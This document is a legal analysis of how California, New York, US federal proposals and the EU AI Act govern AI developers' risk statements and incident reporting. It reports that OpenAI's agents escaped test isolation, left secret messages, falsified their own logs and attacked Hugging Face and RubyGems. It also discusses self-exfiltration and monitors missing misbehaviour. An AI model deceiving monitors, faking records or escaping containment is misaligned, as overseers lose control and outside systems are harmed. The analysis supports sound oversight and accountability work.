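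Legislators added the exception late, along with the lower penalty, to answer opponents of the bill. The act does not specify who must prove good faith. In California civil cases, the party that relies on an exception usually has to prove it applies. If judges follow that rule here, a developer defending a false assurance would have to produce drafts, test results and witnesses, which would reveal much more than its published reports.

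Judges would also have to decide what "materially" means. In the Exxon case it meant important to a reasonable investor, but California's ban mentions neither investors nor customers. A court could reasonably ask whether a statement would matter to officials deciding how to respond to a danger, or to people exposed to it. A developer would argue for a narrower test, that the statement must matter to investors or customers.

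### Three statements tested against the ban

Suppose a chief executive tells customers that the company's latest model can shut down a national power grid on its own, when the model has failed every internal test of that ability. This warning is a false and exaggerated claim about an existing model, and the company has the test results that contradict it. The statement would violate the ban unless the executive had other good evidence for it.

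An assurance can be just as easy to test. In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its safeguards block all requests for help with biological weapons, even though 8 out of 100 attempts got through in a test the week before. If the person who wrote the announcement knew about the test, the company has no good-faith defence. If the writer did not know, the company could plead an honest mistake, but it would struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish such a claim without consulting its own testers.

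Anthropic's July assurance about its safeguards fits the act less well. None of the incidents came close to the act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so Anthropic could argue that the assurance was about ordinary computer security. Bonta could reply that filters against hacking are part of how the company manages the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The FTC would not have this problem, because consumer law has no such threshold.

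Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction would almost certainly not violate the ban. The ban applies to developers, and he was speaking for himself. Even if a judge attributed the post to Anthropic, the forecast is about AI over the next decade, and many of the models he fears do not exist yet. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing. The attorney general also could not prove the figure false, and Hubinger appears to believe it.

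An investigator would be more interested in Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because it is a claim about how the company manages risk, made by the person who leads the work. If Anthropic had published a document implying that it had such a plan, Hubinger would be an important witness.

### Whether the ban covers exaggeration

Legislators were mainly worried about companies that conceal danger. The committee's analysis quotes the expert group whose report inspired the act. The group compared what AI developers know about their models with what tobacco companies knew about smoking. Newport and other critics instead accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger.

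The ban probably covers false statements that exaggerate catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it, because nothing in the provision limits it to one direction. In the act's introductory findings, the legislature also calls for "timely and accurate information", which exaggeration would undermine as much as concealment. A developer could cite the committee's tobacco comparison to argue for a narrower reading, but judges usually give more weight to a law's words than to a committee's description of its purpose.

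The ban would still be hard to enforce against warnings, since most of them are forecasts or opinions. They also tend to appear in political debate, where First Amendment protection is strongest. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for lying about a military medal, and most of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. California would have a stronger case if a company used an invented danger to sell a product or win a contract.

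SB 53 does not require companies to discuss catastrophic risk in public outside the required reports, so the ban gives them another reason to stay silent. The good-faith exception weakens that reason for companies that have some evidence for their statements, which is a reasonable argument for the exception even if legislators added it to satisfy industry.

### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

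The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In August, House Democrats asked about the same decision.

Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that OpenAI therefore needed special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's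 wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacked this capability. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, whose sister organisation had sponsored the bill, also rejected the defence about wording, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

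The accusation involves two possible violations, a misleading statement and a failure to comply with the framework, and OpenAI's defence is stronger against the first. Its statement that it was "confident in our compliance" may qualify for the good-faith exception even if it was wrong, particularly since OpenAI had published its interpretation. But the exception covers only statements, and the act separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. An honest misreading is no defence to that second violation, though it might lower the penalty.

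OpenAI's files could settle much of the dispute. Drafts of the framework would show whether OpenAI meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy. Messages from the weeks before the release would show whether staff relied on that reading then or thought of it only after noticing that the safeguards were missing. The results of the indirect tests would show how much evidence OpenAI had that the model lacked autonomy, although someone would still have to judge whether those tests were any good.

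The Midas Project could not sue over this because the act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December there were no reports of a lawsuit under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and don't violate it.

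### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July intrusion

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
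- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told an Assembly hearing that OpenAI's hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only category that might apply was deception. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI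 was running.

Mission Local, citing METR's study, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and has an obvious interest in the answer. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known about the logs. The office later commented that legislators did not intend SB 53 to make companies report every cybersecurity incident, which is true but does not address the logs. Bonta could ask OpenAI whether anyone there considered reporting the incident and why they decided not to, though OpenAI might claim privilege for its lawyers' part in the decision.

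The state might learn little even from a reported incident. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report is exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must combine and anonymise the incidents it has reviewed in a yearly report.

The high threshold reflects what legislators knew in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), prepared by staff for a hearing that May, described the risks of frontier models as, for the moment, "speculative and remote". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said at the August 2026 hearing that none of the companies' models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is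 actually complying with SB 53."

OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act on 21 August, the day after Alabama subpoenaed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a proposal to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but perhaps not an incident in May, reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, because a hijacker can deface or take over a site without reading anything confidential.

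The Legislature was then in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that OpenAI might be too late. In late October, California lawmakers questioned AI executives at another hearing and were still calling for new safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 colleagues (2026), also concludes that California still needs to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

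Bonta has begun investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. He said he was watching whether the AI industry complies with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He also has leverage that other states lack, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If the committee reviewed the prototype before the tests began, its records would show how dangerous OpenAI's own reviewers thought it was.

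Bonta's office may also be better prepared than most to read such records. He planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

### Protection for employees who report

An attorney general is unlikely to discover from published reports alone that an assurance contradicts an internal test, so the law's protection for employees is important. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause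 to believe the information reveals a violation or danger.

Because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation, a tester who sees the company publish a false assurance can report it without showing that the model is dangerous. If the company then fires the tester, the tester must show that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate reasons.

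Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves intact, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, so "illusion" is too strong for reports of misleading statements. The criticism is fairer for dangers that involve no violation of law, because the act does not protect a product engineer with no safety role who reports one.

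Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously through an internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. These records would help establish what a company's leaders knew and when. Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, unlike the list of names that Alabama demanded from OpenAI without promising secrecy.

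None of these provisions protects someone who goes to a journalist or posts on X, as Coxon did. An employee who thinks a company's public warnings are exaggerated, or its assurances false, is safest reporting that to an official, who may never make it public.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act

Ziosi describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials verify the companies' claims. SB 53 is much stronger on company-designed practices and disclosure than on verification. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

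New York's RAISE Act gives officials somewhat stronger tools than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to her announcement, large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The greatest improvement may be the new office, because its staff will have the job of examining AI developers, while California's emergency officials receive reports among many other duties.

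Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill uses California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion but counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

The bill would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. Such an audit would have addressed the Midas Project's accusation, because someone other than OpenAI would have decided what the framework required.

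The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would face a harder test. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether their precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Applying that standard requires some view of how likely a catastrophe is. An assessor might not give a number, but would have to explain why the risk was acceptable. None of the companies at New York City's hearing did that when Menin asked them to quantify the risk. The assessor's estimate could be as uncertain as Hubinger's, but it would come from someone outside the company.

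The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Required facts and required opinions

A law that makes companies report on risk can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. The rules are most lenient for routine commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

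*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a limit to that leniency. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued. California argued that it was only asking for facts about existing policies, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reasoned that a company could not fill in the reports without expressing a view on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and held that the requirement would probably fail it. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

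The same court had decided a case closer to AI safety a few weeks earlier. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about potential harm. A developer could use the same reasoning to challenge a duty to assess catastrophic risk. California could answer that the children's law was largely about harm from what people read and watch, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

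A required warning can also become a required opinion when scientists disagree about the risk. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because one international agency considered it a probable cause of cancer while most regulators did not. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause human extinction. If a state ordered developers to print "This technology may destroy humanity" on their products, it would probably lose in court, even though some of the developers' own executives have said much the same.

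SB 53 is more cautious than that. Some of what it requires developers to disclose is plain fact, such as a model's release date, the involvement of outside evaluators and the date of an incident. Summaries of risk assessments involve more judgement, but the judgement is the company's own, and the state does not tell it what to conclude. A challenger would have a better argument against a law that required every developer to calculate and publish a probability of catastrophe, particularly if the challenger considered any such number meaningless.

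Later rulings support the same conclusion but do not settle the question. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but not a related law requiring them to report their emissions. Its brief order did not explain the difference, though an emissions figure is more factual than a forecast of risk. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which xAI had argued exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. That ruling helps California less with SB 53, because a summary of training data describes what a company has already done rather than a future risk.

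Asking a company how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe requires it to state an opinion. Investigators can reduce the compelled-speech problem by asking instead whether the company has estimated that probability and what figure it wrote down, which are factual questions about what happened inside the company. A subpoena for the estimate itself reduces the problem further, because the company wrote the document before the state asked for it.

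## The European Commission's power to request information and test models

The European Union's AI Act goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring developers to assess the most serious risks of their models and by letting officials test the models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Unlike the FTC, the Commission can fine an uncooperative company without first going to court.

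The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. It presumes that a model qualifies if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission, officials can add other models because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must obey the rules even if its offices are elsewhere, so the Commission would not need to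 find a local victim, as Alabama may have to.

### From a request to a fine

Suppose the Commission wanted to test OpenAI's August claim that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. It could hold an optional "structured dialogue" with the company, then send a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the official text, says the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies. It does not have to suspect a violation. OpenAI's lawyers could reply for the company, but OpenAI would remain responsible for any errors.

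If the reply was inadequate, the AI Office could evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through an API, the interface other software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In this example, they could test the guardrails with a series of hacking tasks like those of July and count how many got through. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, even if compliance is not in question, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office.

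The Commission could then ask OpenAI to make changes. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also restrict sales of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers to fix the problem during a dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as designed to escalate from requests to evaluations to measures. However, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn. In practice, officials would want test results before taking such a drastic step, since they would have to defend it in court.

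*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

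The Commission can fine a company for a careless answer as well as a dishonest one. If Anthropic had told the Commission in August that it had found every incident, the dispute would have been over whether its July search was negligent, rather than whether it had lied. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises developers to set up legal review and accuracy checks before any request arrives.

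No court has yet ruled on a request under the AI Act, but two judgments about the Commission's competition investigations suggest what a developer could withhold. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers are not privileged. If judges apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could obtain in-house legal advice that a developer might withhold from Alabama or the FTC. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the court held that the Commission may demand facts and documents that help prove a violation but may not force a company to admit one. OpenAI might therefore refuse to say whether it had failed to assess a risk, but it would have to list the assessments it had made and their dates.

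### When the powers took effect

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office did not gain the power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The first major amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force at about the same time, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). TechStory reports that the amendment postponed several deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to late 2027 and 2028 but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's online copy of the Act labels amended passages, and none of the four articles on requests, evaluations, measures and fines is labelled.

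The Act contains two incident-reporting duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Some accounts say incident reporting starts in August 2027, but this is wrong for new general-purpose models. August 2027 was the original date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices. It is also when the Act starts to apply to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to a European Commission FAQ. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so the later date does not apply to that model.

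### What a developer must already have on file

Every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model by recognised methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

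The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, sets out these duties in detail. Companies may sign it to show that they comply. The first signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and has to show the Commission some other adequate way of doing so.

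Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office a report on each covered model when it releases the model. The report must explain why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and describe its tests and their results, with samples of what the model did. The company must also supply any reports by outside evaluators. The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Commission listed the same four in a July statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

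The chapter also requires a signatory to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each of these risks. Unlike an American investigator with a subpoena, the Commission can therefore expect to find an estimate, and the method behind it, for every covered model that a signatory has released since the duties began. The estimate may not be very informative, because the Code accepts words or a position on a risk matrix instead of a number, so a company could comply by writing "low" and giving its reasons. Each estimate would also cover only one model, so it would not show how Hubinger arrived at a figure for all AI over the next decade.

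Release triggers the report, so the AI Office would have to ask for one on a prototype like the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Whether OpenAI had to report its intrusions

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. American state laws probably did not require it to tell anyone, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues. But OpenAI filed no formal report about an attack in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a third case, a breach of an Australian government health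 portal in June.

Whether the law required those reports depends on the meaning of "serious incident". Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch examine the phrase in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The Act's definition lists four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
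- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, then reused it unchanged when they added rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. A model that breaks into a computer may cause none of the four outcomes the definition covers. For the Hugging Face intrusion, Bastians and Herbosch think only harm to property is plausible, and in this law "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report even the case it did report. The RubyGems attack would fall outside the definition for the same reason. The Australian breach might have exposed private medical records, but EU obligations would rarely protect patients in Australia.

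The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", with cyberattacks as an example. This evidently covers breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on it, because the guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. The Code is clearer. Signatories must report when their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, and must send a first report within five days of learning of it.

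On this broader reading, OpenAI probably should have reported the RubyGems attack if the breach was serious and a model covered by the Act was involved. Neither the guidelines nor the Code explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Bastians and Herbosch find some indications of seriousness in the Hugging Face case: about 1,200 agents got around the barriers that isolated them from the internet and from one another, some 700 joined the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts. The public knows too little about the Australian breach to assess it in the same way. Neither document binds a court, so OpenAI could defend not reporting the attack by relying on the Act's own definition.

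Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count as serious incidents and to say whether near misses do. They also suggest rewarding companies that report, perhaps with a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, which gives people who report a mistake some protection from punishment. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission could still fine the company for whatever the report revealed.

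### Models that escape during testing

A developer could also argue that the Act does not apply to its tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its view as soon as possible.

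The exemption would be a good defence for a company whose only misbehaving model was an internal prototype. It helps OpenAI less in the Hugging Face incident, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol's involvement had brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI had to describe the prototype's role too. In their view, a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" the law requires.

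The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If that duty started only on release day, the word "development" would add very little to it. Officials could therefore treat the intrusion as evidence that OpenAI had assessed Sol's risks badly, even if the test itself was exempt. They would need records from before July, such as records of the response to the June alert about suspicious scanning, to show that the assessment was poor when OpenAI made it.

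### The requests sent since August 2026

Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions on 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent the first compulsory requests in late August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts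 With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

By 12 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the intrusions, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays this account from the news outlet Rapporteur.

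The Commission's question about monitoring is the closest it is known to have come to testing a claim about future catastrophe. Many developers' assurances depend on staff being able to notice when a model misbehaves. If a company's own tests show that monitors catch less misbehavior with each generation of models, they would support part of what Kokotajlo told New York City's council, that companies are getting worse at detecting misaligned models.

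On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the people who described the plan said the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. By then there were no public reports of an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

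The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They now have to read replies from more than 30 companies, along with reports on new models and incidents. Sending a request takes little effort, but seriously evaluating a frontier model could occupy a specialist team for weeks. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other advocacy groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to become able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored, and to use the full range of its powers if the replies are unsatisfactory.

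### Differences from the American demands

The Commission is better placed than any of the American investigators to examine a developer's assurance about a current model, because it can act without a consumer having been misled and can check the claim by testing the model.

The Commission has weaker means of finding out what people at the company believe. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials question employees under oath or search an office. The Commission could ask for internal messages only if it needed them to assess compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Messages about whether a model was safe to release would easily meet that condition, but messages expressing a chief executive's private doubts about a forecast made on a podcast probably would not.

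The public may see little of what the Commission collects. Article 55 extends the Act's confidentiality rules to everything officials obtain under that article, including trade secrets. The Commission has not released its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic or their replies, whereas Casar published his correspondence with both companies and New York's council questioned companies in public. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An American agency with such an agreement could get information from the Commission that a developer had not given the agency directly.

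None of these duties requires a developer's public warnings to be accurate. An executive who exaggerated the risk of extinction to journalists would not breach Article 55, though repeating the exaggeration in an answer to the Commission could lead to a fine. The Commission could still compare the public warnings with the confidential reports. A company can tell the public that AI could kill everyone and tell the AI Office that the risk from its latest model is acceptable without contradicting itself, because the public warning is mostly about models that do not exist yet.

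## Documents released through private lawsuits and Anthropic's share offering

The European Commission keeps what developers tell it confidential, but a private lawsuit can make a company's internal messages public. Much of what outsiders know about AI executives' private views comes from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026.

### How discovery documents reach the public

Discovery produces documents, written answers and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. The two sides usually agree early to a protective order, in which the judge restricts who may read material that its owner marks confidential. The public seldom sees such material before someone files it in court or shows it at trial.

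It is harder to keep a document secret once it is in the court's files. In the federal courts of California and neighbouring states, a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal a document filed on the merits of a case. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) likewise puts the burden on whoever wants confidentiality. In a shareholder suit against Upstart, a lender that uses AI, the investment firm Third Point wanted exhibits to stay sealed. The judge refused, although the parties had filed them under a protective order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, *Opinion and Order*). Trade secrets are the usual exception. Before Musk's trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the parties discuss how to handle Microsoft's proprietary documents (*Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

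Outsiders can also ask a judge to unseal court files. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. The court sealed part of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal it, neither side objected, and the judge granted the request (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, *Order Unsealing Records*, 2025). Journalists or safety researchers could do the same in a suit over an AI incident, but only for documents filed with the court.

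### The evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. OpenAI answered that Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Both sides therefore had a reason to search old messages for evidence of motive.

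Thousands of pages became public in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director. More followed during the trial that spring, and The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the exhibits.

In one exhibit, an email exchange from June 2015, Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk and wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The private message matches the public one, which is some evidence that he meant the public warning. But he was writing to a rich potential backer known for warning about AI, so he had a reason to stress safety in private too.

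A message from 2 January 2016 shows a wider gap between OpenAI's public statements and its founders' private ones. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article that warned that an unscrupulous person could use openly shared work to build an unsafe system that improved itself very fast. He wrote that sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

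OpenAI itself published that exchange in March 2024, days after Musk first sued. It later released more of the founders' emails from 2016 and 2017 to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Discovery lets an opponent look for the emails a company leaves out when it publishes only those that help its case.

Musk's lawyers filed an email of 20 September 2017 in which Sutskever objected to the control Musk wanted over a planned for-profit arm. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks). He feared that Musk could become that dictator. In the same email, he asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. If a close colleague could not tell what Altman believed, investigators reading the correspondence years later may not be able to either.

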